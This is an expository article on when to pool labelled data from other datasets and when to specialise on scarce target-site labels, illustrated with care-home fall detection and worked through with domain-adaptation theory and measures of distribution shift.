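# When to train one model across datasets and when to specialise on the target's own labels

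## The choice between one model for all datasets and one for the target

A supervised machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers, and it tends to work best on data that resemble those examples. Builders often have few labelled examples from the place where the model will run and many from other hospitals, cameras or languages. They can train one general model on everything, train only on the few local examples, or train broadly first and then specialise on the local examples. Research on this choice goes by names such as transfer learning, domain adaptation and personalisation. The best choice depends on how many local labels there are, how the new place differs from the old ones, and the model's capacity, which is roughly the number of parameters that training can adjust.

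### A care home, nine datasets and about twenty falls a year

Suppose a care home wants cameras that alert staff when a resident falls. In *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, Ryu and Jung (2026) converted nine public collections of fall videos to a common format, giving 2,697 short clips, of which 1,202 show a fall. Most are staged in laboratories, in homes or outdoors under fixed security cameras. One collection contains accident videos from the web. None of the clips come from this care home, which has its own corridors, camera angles and wheelchairs.

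A care home collects its own labelled falls slowly. *Interactions during falls with environmental objects* (Shishov, Komisar and colleagues, 2024) draws on 3,003 falls filmed at two long-term care homes in British Columbia between January 2007 and March 2020. The cameras covered common areas but not bedrooms or bathrooms. An earlier paper from the same project, *Development and validation of a questionnaire for analyzing real-life falls*, lists the homes at 312 and 236 beds. That is about 0.4 filmed falls per bed per year, or some 20 a year in a 50-bed home. The rate is rough because coverage varied widely. In 2010 the researchers obtained video of 65% of the common-area falls in one home and 28% in the other. Clips without a fall are plentiful, so the number of filmed falls limits how quickly a home can build a labelled set. A 50-bed home would need about three months to collect five labelled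 falls and a year to collect twenty.

The nine public collections are the source datasets, meaning labelled datasets that were collected elsewhere and differ from the target in some way. The target is the distribution on which the home will use and judge the model, which here is the home's own video. Target labels are the clips from that video that staff have labelled for training, and the label budget is the number of those clips.

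Most models for such inputs have two parts. The representation is the set of learned features that the model computes from an input, and the head is the small final layer that turns those features into a prediction. In one of Ryu and Jung's six detectors, a fixed image network supplies 3,072 numbers per clip and the trainable head has 3,073 parameters. In another, training adjusts all 86.2 million parameters of a video network. Twenty falls constrain the 3,073 parameters poorly and the 86.2 million hardly at all, so what else goes into the training matters a great deal.

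The home could use one of three models. A pooled model trains on all the source datasets together, along with any target labels. A target-only model learns about falls from target labels alone, though it may start from a generic pretrained network, such as one trained to recognise everyday actions. A source-initialised model trains on the source datasets first and then on target labels alone. For that last step, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to copy every parameter of the source model except the output layer, add a new output layer with random values, and train on the target data. The original output layer can stay if the source and target share the same classes, such as fall and non-fall, but must be replaced if the classes differ.

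There are no target labels on the day of installation, so the home can only run a model trained on the sources. Zero-target evaluation means training and selecting such a model without any target data, then testing it on the target.

### Which data to train on, and whether every site gets the same predictor

People who ask "one model or many?" often conflate the choice of training data with the separate choice of whether to deploy the same predictor at every site.

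In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million laboratory results from four US medical centres to predict whether an antibiotic would work against a patient's infection. They trained on the pooled data with and without the hospital's identity as an input, which let the model treat hospitals differently. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The median difference was below 0.001, so a site-specific predictor gained almost nothing over a shared one trained on the same data. All four hospitals had contributed training data, though, so we can conclude little from the comparison about a hospital that had not.

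The decisions also combine in other ways. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) distinguishes training one model on a mix of local and global data from mixing a local model with a global one. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) does something like the second by combining candidate models, some trained on pooled data and some on a single site's. A source-initialised model is another combination, since it has learned from every dataset but predicts for one site.

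### Why pooling and initialising are not the same thing

Pooled and source-initialised models can train on exactly the same clips and still turn out different, because the source clips stay in a pooled model's training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) until the end. Suppose we take 960 source clips, about the size of the pools that Ryu and Jung build from eight datasets, and add 40 local clips, 20 falls and 20 non-falls. If every clip counts equally, the target clips carry 4% of the weight in the loss.

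In a toy model with one adjustable number and squared error, suppose the source clips favour the value 0 and the target clips favour 1. The pooled optimum is the average over all clips, 0.04, and longer training does not move the model past it. A model initialised from the source starts at 0 and then trains on the target loss alone. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, the gap after t updates is 0.9^t, which is 35% after 10 updates, 6% after 26, and approaches zero as training continues. Pooled source data therefore bias the model for as long as they stay in the loss, whereas the influence of a source-trained starting point fades with further target training.

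In a model with many parameters, part of the starting point can survive even very long training. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, begin from the remark that fine-tuning differs from ordinary training on the target only in the initial weights. They then treat linear regression with fewer target examples than input dimensions, noise-free labels, and training until the error on those examples is zero. Write θ_S for the source weights and θ_T for the true target weights. The final weights are

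P⊥ θ_S + P∥ θ_T,

where P∥ keeps the directions in which the target examples vary and P⊥ keeps all the others. The target data overwrite the source weights wherever they carry information and leave them alone elsewhere. If every local clip comes from one corridor in daylight, whatever the model learned about dark rooms stays as the sources left it. The error that remains comes only from those untouched directions, and only to the extent that source and target disagree there. Real networks are not linear, and practitioners usually stop well before the error reaches zero, so more of the source persists than the formula implies.

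### Three ways in which a target can differ

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), whose *OmniFall* benchmark combines eight staged datasets, point out that staged falls show healthy actors in controlled settings with safety equipment. Among the 1,759 real falls from standing height that Shishov and colleagues analysed, 60% involved contact with furniture, a wall, another person or some other object after the fall had begun. Another 1,199 of the filmed falls started from below standing height. Any observer would call all of these falls, but staged training data contains few like them.

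Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, but not in what it looks like. Falls make up 45% of Ryu and Jung's clips, but in a corridor they might be one video window in a thousand. Suppose a detector whose probabilities are accurate on the public clips gives a window a 90% chance of being a fall, or odds of 9. Dividing by the odds of a fall in the training data, 1,202 to 1,495 or 0.80, leaves the evidence from the window itself, about 11. Multiplying that by the corridor's odds, 1 to 999, gives 0.011, or a chance of about 1%. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built the same correction into their antibiotic tool, with the local resistance rate as its input. The correction needs no retraining and does not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

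Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so the same clip should be labelled differently in different datasets. Ryu and Jung label a clip positive only if it contains the transition into a fall, so a person already lying on the floor is a negative. The two Canadian homes defined a fall as an unexpected event in which a resident comes to rest on the ground, the floor or a lower level. Staff who label video from incident reports might well mark a resident already on the floor as a positive. Such disagreement was one reason Schneider and colleagues re-annotated all eight staged datasets from scratch.

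Most real targets mix the three, but the distinction is useful because it affects what kind of target data can help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) illustrates this with points in a plane and a model that must use either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate, given that one of them works for both source and target. If the wrong coordinate fails on the source data, source data are enough to rule it out. If both work on the source but the target points lie far from any source point along one of them, unlabelled target data identify the wrong one. If both fit the source data and the unlabelled target data but give conflicting labels for the target, only target labels can settle the choice, although a few are enough.

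### What source data buy and what they cost

Twenty local falls are a small sample, and a model trained only on them would have come out differently if other residents had fallen that year. The size of that variation is the model's variance. Adding hundreds of source clips reduces variance but introduces bias, which is the error from fitting the model to actors in laboratories. Collecting more of the same staged clips does not remove this bias. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* describes the trade-off as one between a "large but inaccurate" source set and a "small but accurate" target set.

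As target labels accumulate, the target-only model's variance falls and the source datasets help less. If the sources differ enough from the target, the target-only model beats the pooled one once the number of target labels passes a crossover point.

Theorists appear to disagree about how sharp the choice is. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove for a class of well-behaved losses that one jointly trained model is optimal in the worst case when the sites differ by less than a threshold, and that purely local training is optimal when they differ by more. *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) finds that, when the weight on each source can vary, the best solution always uses all the source samples, because discarding them gives up some reduction in variance.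 The two results are probably closer than they sound, since sources can stay in the loss with weights near zero, which is practically the same as local training.

When the cost exceeds the benefit, the result is negative transfer: using source data makes the result on the target worse than leaving it out. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, insist that the comparison keep the algorithm fixed. Writing R for the error on the target, A for the algorithm, S for the source data and T for the target data, negative transfer occurs when

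R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)).

If a pooled model is compared with the best possible target-only method, harm from the added data can't be separated from the difference between methods. Negative transfer therefore depends on how the source data are used and how many target labels are available, as well as on the data themselves. The same nine collections might hurt when pooled but help as a starting point, and they might help a home with five labelled falls but hurt one with five thousand. Wang and colleagues note that with no target labels the alternative is close to guessing, so nearly any source helps, whereas with abundant labels even a slightly different source can do harm.

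### Best on average or best at this site

F1 depends on class frequencies and on the threshold at which an alarm goes off, whereas AUROC depends on neither. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are real falls, and recall, the share of falls that raise an alarm. A detector that catches 90% of falls and gives a false alarm on 10% of other windows has an F1 for falls of 0.89 when 45% of the windows are falls. When one window in a thousand is a fall, the F1 is 0.02 and staff will switch the detector off, although its AUROC is unchanged. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Schneider and colleagues report it for their 16 classes of posture and movement, which are very unevenly represented.

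Their F1 scores for falls, on a scale to 100, also show that a model's score on its own dataset can be a poor guide to its performance at another site. A video network trained on the staged dataset Le2i scored 100 on Le2i's own test clips but 58.8 on real accident videos, the best result among the seven single-dataset models they tested this way. Training on all eight staged datasets raised the score on accidents only slightly, to 61.2.

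With several sites to score, someone has to decide whose result counts. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, predicted 12 complications in intensive-care patients at three US hospital systems. For LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, they compared each system's own model with one trained on the data of all three:

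| Hospital system | AUROC, own model | AUROC, pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Northwestern | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Mean | 0.793 | 0.795 |

The pooled model scores higher on average, but two of the three systems score slightly higher with their own models. Those two gaps are within the margins of error of 0.012 to 0.016, so they don't give either system a firm reason to train its own model. The pooled model's higher average isn't a firm reason for these systems to use it either.

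The divergence can be much larger. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six language models on clinical reasoning, code explanation, legal analysis and mathematical word problems. The model with the best pooled result came first only on legal analysis, and the best model for mathematics was third in the pooled ranking. A company that ships one detector to two hundred care homes may reasonably choose the one with the best mean result, perhaps also considering the result for the worst home. A single home should choose by results on its own clips, which requires holding back some of its scarce labels from training.

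## How many target labels make the other datasets unnecessary

The crossover point is easiest to calculate for a model with one parameter, where it is roughly the noise variance divided by the squared bias of the source data. Theorems about classifiers and about groups of sites give much the same ratio. They differ on whether source data should get a small weight or none beyond that point.

### The crossover for a model with one number

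Suppose the care home wants to know how long its residents' falls last on average, with time measured in units that make the variance between individual falls 1. Suppose it also has 10,000 source falls, an invented figure well above what the public collections hold. These last 0.1 units longer on average than the residents' falls because the actors let themselves down gently, so the source data has a bias of 0.1.

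The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias. With n target labels, the target-only estimate is the mean of the home's own falls, which has no bias and a variance of 1/n. The pooled estimate is the mean of all the falls together. Write M for the number of source examples, σ² for the noise variance and b for the bias. Then

pooled error = σ²/(n + M) + (M/(n + M))² b².

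With 10,000 source falls, the variance is tiny, but the squared bias stays close to 0.01 until target labels make up a sizeable share of the pool.

| Target labels | Target-only | Unweighted pooling | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0081 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0084 | 0.0009 |

Setting the target-only error σ²/n equal to the pooled error and solving for n gives the crossover point:

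n = σ² / (b² − σ²/M).

The crossover is 101 labels in the example. When source data are plentiful, σ²/M is negligible and the crossover is close to σ²/b², here 100. Doubling the bias lowers it to about 25, and halving the bias raises it to about 420. If b² is no larger than σ²/M (here, a bias of 0.01 or less), pooling is better at every label budget and no crossover exists. A 50-bed home that films about 20 falls a year would need about five years to collect 100 labels.

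Near the crossover, the bias is about as large as the standard error of the target-only mean. A test at the 5% level would detect a bias of that size only about one time in six. So when a home is close to its crossover, its own labels are not enough to determine which side it is on.

### The best weight for the source data

Unweighted pooling lets the size of the source datasets decide how much they count. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve the one-number problem with an adjustable weight instead. Give the target mean the weight α and the source mean the weight 1 − α. The squared error is then

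α² σ²/n + (1 − α)² (σ²/M + b²),

and the weight that minimises it is

α* = (σ²/M + b²) / (σ²/n + σ²/M + b²).

If the home knows only an upper limit on the bias, putting that limit in place of b minimises the worst-case error.

In the example, the best weight on the target data, α*, is 0.20 with 25 target labels, 0.50 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000. The weight on the source data keeps shrinking as target labels are added but never reaches zero. The error at the best weight is 1/(n + 99), so the source data always help as much as 99 extra target labels would. They cut the error by 80% when the home has 25 labels of its own, by 9% when it has 1,000 and by 1% when it has 10,000.

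*Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* derives the same trade-off for models fitted by maximum likelihood, assuming large samples and a small shift. It gives each source example a weight of 1/(1 + tM), where t is the squared bias relative to the noise variance and M is the number of source examples. Here t is 0.01 and M is 10,000, so each source fall counts as 1/101 of a target fall. Even a million source falls would together count as about 100 target falls.

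Throwing away part of the source data is a cruder way to limit its influence than reducing its weight. With 100 target labels, the best number of source falls to pool at full weight is 100, which gives an error of 0.0075. Keeping all 10,000 at the right weight gives an error of 0.0050, because the mean of 10,000 source falls is much less noisy than the mean of 100.

In a source-initialised model, the number of training steps can set the weight on the target data. Suppose again that each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the target optimum. A model that starts at the source mean then puts weight 1 − 0.9^t on the target mean after t updates. Stopping after 2 updates with 25 labels, 7 with 100 or 23 with 1,000 brings the error to within 1% of the error under the best weighting. Training to convergence gives the target-only mean, whose error is 0.04 at 25 labels. In this toy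 model, the target-only estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one once there are enough labels, but a source-initialised estimate that stops at the right time has lower error than the target-only one at every label budget.

### Several sources and many parameters

The nine public fall collections each have their own bias, and these biases may partly cancel. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives a formula in which the source biases matter only through their weighted average. Suppose the 10,000 falls came in equal parts from nine datasets whose biases were independent, centred on zero and typically 0.1 in size. The expected squared bias of the pool would be a ninth of 0.01, and the crossover would rise from 101 labels to about 990. A bias that all the datasets share, such as one caused by using staged falls, does not cancel.

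A model with d parameters has d times the variance if each parameter is equally noisy. The squared bias becomes the squared distance between the source and target parameters, so the crossover is roughly dσ² divided by that squared distance. At a fixed distance, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many target labels before it can do without the sources. But if every added parameter has its own bias of 0.1, the squared distance also grows in proportion to d and the crossover stays at 100 labels, so the parameter count alone doesn't determine the crossover. The formula doesn't hold for a network with far more parameters than labels.

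### A threshold for classifiers

Classifiers make errors at a rate, so the calculation has to change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a classifier that minimises α times its error on the target labels plus 1 − α times its error on the source labels. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true target error is at most

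e* + 4 √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/M) √(2d log(2(n + M + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) + 2(1 − α)A,

where

A = ½ div + 4 √((2d log(2u) + log(8/δ))/u) + λ.

The pieces have these meanings:

- e* is the lowest target error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach.
- The product of square roots allows for sampling error. It rises with d, which here is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 1,600 input features has d = 1,601. For given sample sizes, the product is smallest when every example counts equally.
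- A is the cost of relying on source data, and the bound charges it in proportion to the source weight.
- Within A, div compares the inputs. Take two classifiers of the chosen type and find how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest gap between those two frequencies, over all pairs, is half of div.
- Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate div, and the square root in A allows for having only u of them from each side.
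- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that a single classifier can reach. It is large under concept shift, when no classifier suits both datasets, and unlabelled data can't reveal it.

To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop the additive constants and treat the sampling term as roughly √d times √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/M). The answer depends on D² = d/A². Once n reaches D², the bound is lowest at α = 1, with no weight on the source data however much of it there is. Below that threshold the best weight is

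α* = n/(n + M) × (1 + M/√(D²(n + M) − nM)).

In the worked example, d is 1,601 and A is 0.715, so D² is about 3,130. With 10,000 source examples, the formula gives α* = 0.03 for 100 target labels, 0.27 for 1,000 and 0.73 for 2,500. With 3,130 or more target labels, α* is 1. Like the crossover for d parameters, this threshold is capacity divided by a squared distance.

The paper also describes a second phase transition, in which a source dataset that is too small should get no weight even when target labels are few. In the formula, this change is gradual, and α* stays below 1 whenever n is below D² and there is at least one source example. With 1,000 target labels and 10 source examples, α* is 0.996, compared with 0.990 if every example counted equally.

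Their experiment used Amazon reviews, with apparel as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. A linear classifier labelled reviews as positive or negative using 1,600 common words and word pairs. The researchers approximated the distance between two kinds of product by training another classifier to tell their unlabelled reviews apart. They left out λ, since words of praise and complaint mostly carry over between products. More distant sources gave higher error on apparel, and more apparel labels raised the best α. In each comparison, the α that minimised the approximate bound also gave low test error. With enough apparel labels, training on apparel alone was best, however many source reviews were available.

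The experiment is much stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for its specific values. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss, so the bound guaranteed nothing about the error itself. The figure of 3,130 is therefore not a reliable label budget for a real project.

### Zero weight or a small weight

With 1,000 target labels, the one-number calculation still gives the source data 9% of the weight, while a rule like the one Ben-David and colleagues derive would give it none. The results differ because the two calculations combine noise and bias in different ways.

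The bound adds the sampling error from the target labels and the bias from the source data directly. For estimating a single number with unlimited source data, the equivalent bound is α σ/√n + (1 − α)b. This is a straight line in α, so its minimum is at one end or the other. At 100 labels, σ/√n and b are both 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 for every mixture. The actual root-mean-square error is the square root of the sum of the squared terms, which is about 0.07 for an even mixture. The direct sum is therefore a valid upper limit, but it doesn't show the benefit of mixing.

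The same difference explains what happens past the threshold. Shifting a small weight ε from target to source lowers the variance by about 2εσ²/n and adds about ε²(b² + σ²/M) in squared error from the source, so for small enough ε the total error falls. If α = 1 minimises an upper bound, we can't use that bound to show that the source data help, but it doesn't follow that using them does harm.

Zhang, Blanchet and colleagues (2022), in *A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning*, reach the same conclusion for linear regression. They assume a known limit U on the distance between the source and target coefficients. After a change of coordinates, their method mixes the source and target estimates of each coefficient, using weights of the same form as in the one-number problem. Its worst-case error is always lower than that of any method using target labels alone, so negative transfer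 in this sense cannot occur. They also prove that no other method can lower the worst-case error by more than a constant factor of about 26.

In practice someone has to estimate U. Zhang and colleagues did so by cross-validation in simulations with 20 coefficients, 1,000 source examples and 100 target examples. On their scale the target-only error is about 20 and the squared bias is U², so source and target are about equally useful when U is near 4.5. They compared their method with whichever of source-only, target-only and pooled estimation had the lowest error:

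| True distance U | Best simple method | Mixed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 | 18.6 | 12.4 |
| 9.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The gain is largest near the crossover, as in the one-number example. When the source was almost identical to the target, estimating U made the result worse overall, though it was still far better than using target labels alone.

The guarantee fails if the limit is wrong. Suppose the home with 100 labels assumes a bias of 0.1 and weights the two means about equally, but the real bias is 0.5. The weighted mean then has a squared error of 0.064, more than six times the target-only error. It does worse than the target-only mean once the real bias exceeds about 0.17, less than twice the assumed value.

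### When every site is a target

A company with fifty care homes must decide for all of them at once whether to train one joint model or a separate model on each home's own labels. The theorem by Chen and colleagues covers this situation and shows that either joint or purely local training is optimal in the worst case. Let m be the number of sites and N the total number of examples. Let R² be the average squared distance between each site's best parameters and the mean of those parameters over all sites.

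The excess risk of a model is its expected loss minus the lowest loss possible at that site. Up to constants, the theorem bounds the average excess risk by 1/N + R² for the global model and by m/N for local models. In the worst case, no method can improve on the smaller of these bounds by more than a constant factor. The global model is therefore optimal when R² is below about m/N, and local training is optimal when R² is larger.

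If the sites are equal in size, each has n = N/m labels, so m/N is 1/n. Local training becomes preferable once n exceeds about 1/R², which is the one-number crossover with a noise variance of 1. For example, if fifty homes have R = 0.1, the crossover is about 100 labels per home, so they should share a model if each has 40 labels and train their own if each has 400.

Choosing between the global and local models does not require knowing R. Chen and colleagues suggest training both, measuring their test errors and deploying the better one. This strategy is optimal under their theorem, but only in the loose sense that the theorem uses.

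The theorem's most important limitation is that it ignores constant factors. In the one-number problem, the better of the pooled and target-only estimates has at most twice the squared error of the best weighting. Because the theorem ignores this factor of two, it doesn't contradict the finding that some source weight always helps. At 100 labels, though, removing that factor would reduce error as much as adding another 99 labelled falls, which would take about five more years of filming in a 50-bed home. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that either baseline is good enough in practice.

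The proof also assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point. Generalised linear models can meet this condition, but deep networks generally don't. The matching lower limit also requires sites of roughly equal size. If R² is only an average over sites, the guarantee holds only on average too. A global model that is optimal on average could then do badly in a home with unusual rooms, unless that home's own parameters also lie within R of the mean.

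### When more source data keep helping

In the calculations with a fixed bias, even unlimited source data are worth only a limited number of target labels. That limit disappears if the same classifier is best for both source and target, as can happen under covariate shift. More source data then bring the model closer to that classifier, though perhaps slowly. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) measures this rate with a number called the transfer exponent.

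The excess error of a classifier is its error minus the lowest error that any classifier of the same type can reach. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C, every classifier of that type satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error).

With ρ = 1, halving the limit on the source excess error also halves the limit on the target excess error. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, a model's source error must be within 0.01 of the best source error to guarantee that its target error is within 0.1 of the best target error. If the source and target labels are equally noisy, M source examples are worth roughly M^(1/ρ) target labels, ignoring constants. Ten thousand source examples are then worth about 10,000 target labels when ρ is 1, 100 when ρ is 2 and 22 when ρ is 3.

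The exponent is high when source data are sparse around the decision boundary. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a person's downward speed passes a threshold. If the source clips show brisk walking and dramatic falls but few stumbles or slow slides, a badly placed threshold will make hardly any mistakes on them but many in a home where slow slides are common. Transfer from the home to the clips would be easy, so the exponent, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on which dataset is the source. It can fall below 1 if the source examples cluster near the boundary, and they can then be more useful than target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer, and cleaner labels in the source can have a similar effect.

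One of their examples also shows that distances like div can mislead. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target inputs between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold for both is ½. The target error of any threshold is at most twice its source error, so source data can drive both to zero. But the largest gap between the two errors is ¼, which would suggest that transfer can't get the target error below about ¼. A rule based on this distance would eventually discard harmless data.

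For classifiers with a given exponent, the two authors prove that the best achievable rate is the better of the source-only and target-only rates. The rate is how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, ignoring constants. Their method achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing ρ. It finds all the classifiers whose error on the target labels is within sampling error of the lowest, then picks the one with the lowest source error. Because all of these classifiers do nearly as well as the best one on the target labels, a misleading source can do only limited damage.

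### Protection when the shift is unknown

*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) extends this protection to sources whose best classifier may be wrong for the target. Its method again shortlists the classifiers that fit the target labels to within sampling error, and makes a similar list for the source data. If the lists overlap, the method can choose any classifier on both. If they don't, it chooses the classifier with the lowest source error from a stricter version of the target list. The method needs no estimate of the shift, and with high probability its result matches or beats the target-only rate.

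This is a weaker guarantee than the one Zhang and colleagues give for a known U, because a rate allows a constant-factor loss at any given budget. The shortlists are manageable in linear regression, where the method becomes a convex optimisation problem. Nobody has an equally practical version for large networks, and the authors describe their procedures as mostly theoretical.

When the loss and the family of models are both convex, as in linear regression, the guaranteed rate from combining the source and target datasets is no better than that of the more useful dataset alone, so combining them gains at most a constant factor. The gain can be much larger in other problems. Suppose the model may use only one of two features, and both work equally well on the source data. A few target labels are enough to choose between them, as in the example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The plentiful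 source data can then be used to estimate the chosen feature's coefficient much more precisely than those few labels would allow.

The same paper shows that when you train both models and compare them, the comparison is only as accurate as the target labels held back for it. Suppose a task has only one possible input, 55% of its labels are positive, and the source data have already produced the right classifier. A model trained on 25 target labels learns the wrong majority class 31% of the time, and another 25 held-back labels have the same chance of favouring the wrong class. Choosing between the models this way therefore replaces the right classifier with the wrong one about 9% of the time.

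A more cautious rule keeps the source-trained model unless the target-only model beats it by more than sampling error could explain. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that this rule achieves the better of the two rates, although it misses the larger gains possible when the datasets complement each other.

Pooling has no such protection. If every source label for that single input is negative and every target label is positive, the pooled classifier is wrong as long as source examples outnumber target labels. The form of fine-tuning that the paper analyses also fails in this case, because it limits target training to classifiers that did well on the source, much as freezing most of a network does. A source-initialised model that can still change all its parameters avoids this failure if training on the target continues for long enough.

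## Measuring how far the target differs from the sources

Every formula for the crossover point contains the bias of the source data, which nobody knows when a project starts. Comparing definitions or inputs gives a rough idea of it. The first takes an afternoon, and the second requires unlabelled target data. The most informative checks use up labelled target examples that could otherwise go into training.

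### Label definitions and class frequencies

A care home can look for concept shift before it installs a camera. Staff label 50 public clips by the home's own definition of a fall, without seeing the public labels. Suppose they disagree with the public labels on six clips, perhaps because those clips show a person already on the floor. A model that reproduced the public labels perfectly would then be wrong, by the home's definition, on about 12% of such clips. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 24%.

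Class frequencies are almost as easy to compare. The home's incident log gives a rough rate of falls, which is enough to correct for label shift. It makes sense to compare class frequencies before inputs, because a dataset with more falls also contains a different mix of videos.

### Training a classifier to tell source from target

With unlabelled target data, a builder can measure how different the inputs are by training a classifier to guess which dataset an input came from. The procedure, which Ben-David and colleagues derive from their theory, has four steps:

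1. Take equal numbers of source and target inputs, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Set half of each aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the 0 or 1.
4. Measure its error rate ε on the inputs set aside.

The distance is then

distance = 2(1 − 2ε).

The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it is always right. Suppose the home uses 500 public clips and 500 of its own, and the classifier gets 40 of the 500 held-out clips wrong. Then ε is 0.08 and the distance is 1.68, with a standard error of about 0.05.

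The distance has to be measured on held-out clips, because a linear classifier using the 3,072 features of Ryu and Jung's small detector can separate almost any 500 training clips perfectly. If it were measured on the training clips, the distance would be 2 even between two random halves of one dataset.

In theory, ε should be the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach. A real classifier may not reach it, so the measured distance tends to be too low. The measured distance is also a lower limit on div, the larger distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error, but a valid guarantee would need an upper limit. They used it anyway because the exact quantity is too hard to compute.

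Different class frequencies inflate the distance. Suppose falls look the same in both datasets but make up 45% of the public clips and 0.1% of the home clips. A classifier that assigns every fall to the public data and everything else to the home is wrong on 55% of public clips and 0.1% of home clips. Its ε is 0.28 and the distance is 0.90. Resampling the public clips to match the home's rate of falls before training the classifier removes this effect.

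Distances between inputs can help with choosing a source. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) describes models that predict movement in traffic, pretrained on various datasets and fine-tuned on the Argoverse dataset. Results after fine-tuning were generally better when the source had a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of the gap between two distributions) from Argoverse in feature space.

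### Why the distance can mislead in both directions

A large distance may have nothing to do with the labels. If the home's cameras print the time in a corner of each image, a classifier can use it to tell the datasets apart, giving a distance of nearly 2, while a fall detector that ignores the corner is no less accurate. In the two-coordinate examples from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the distance is also large, yet transfer may still need few target labels. It therefore helps to find out what the classifier relies on, mask it if it is irrelevant, and measure again.

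A small distance doesn't guarantee that a source model will work on the target either. If two homes have identical video but opposite labelling rules for people already on the floor, the distance is 0, yet a model from one home is wrong on every such clip in the other. Estimating λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound would reveal the problem, but they point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

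Forcing the distance to zero can create errors. Some methods learn features whose distribution is the same in source and target, so any detector built on them raises alarms equally often in both. If 45% of source clips and 0.1% of target clips are falls, the detector's error rates on source and target must add up to at least 44.9 percentage points. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that when class frequencies differ between source and target, feature distributions cannot match both overall and within each class, unless one class's distribution is a mixture of the others'.

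### Scoring the source model on target labels

A few target labels reveal problems that unlabelled data can't. Suppose a model trained on the public clips catches 14 of the home's first 20 falls. Its recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. If it catches 95% of the falls in the public clips, the home can be fairly sure that something has changed, but not how much.

The same labels can show whether falls differ from other clips in the same way in the public data and in the home. A fixed network turns every clip into a feature vector. For each set of clips, subtracting the average non-fall vector from the average fall vector gives a direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

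With few labels, though, this cosine is too low. Suppose each of 3,072 features has a variance of 1 within each class and the true class averages are 5 units apart. With 20 falls and 20 non-falls, noise adds about 2 × 3,072/20 = 307 to the squared length of the home's direction, which would otherwise be 25. Even if the true directions are identical and the public one is known exactly, the expected cosine is about 5/√332, or 0.27. Keeping only 20 combined features that preserve the separation would raise it to 0.96. A builder can find the cosine to expect when the true directions match by drawing 20 falls and 20 non-falls from the public data and comparing their direction with that of the rest.

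A low cosine similarity also doesn't prove concept shift. If residents mostly slide from chairs while actors fall from standing, the average fall differs between the two groups even though both groups' falls are labelled by the same definition.

### Splitting the loss between changed inputs and a changed relation

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these causes by how much each one costs a given model. They compare source and target on the inputs that both have in common. Write L(a, b) for the model's average loss on inputs distributed as in a, with labels that follow the relation in b. S is the source, T the target and C the common inputs. The increase in loss from source to target is

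L(T, T) − L(S, S) = [L(C, S) − L(S, S)] + [L(C, T) − L(C, S)] + [L(T, T) − L(C, T)].

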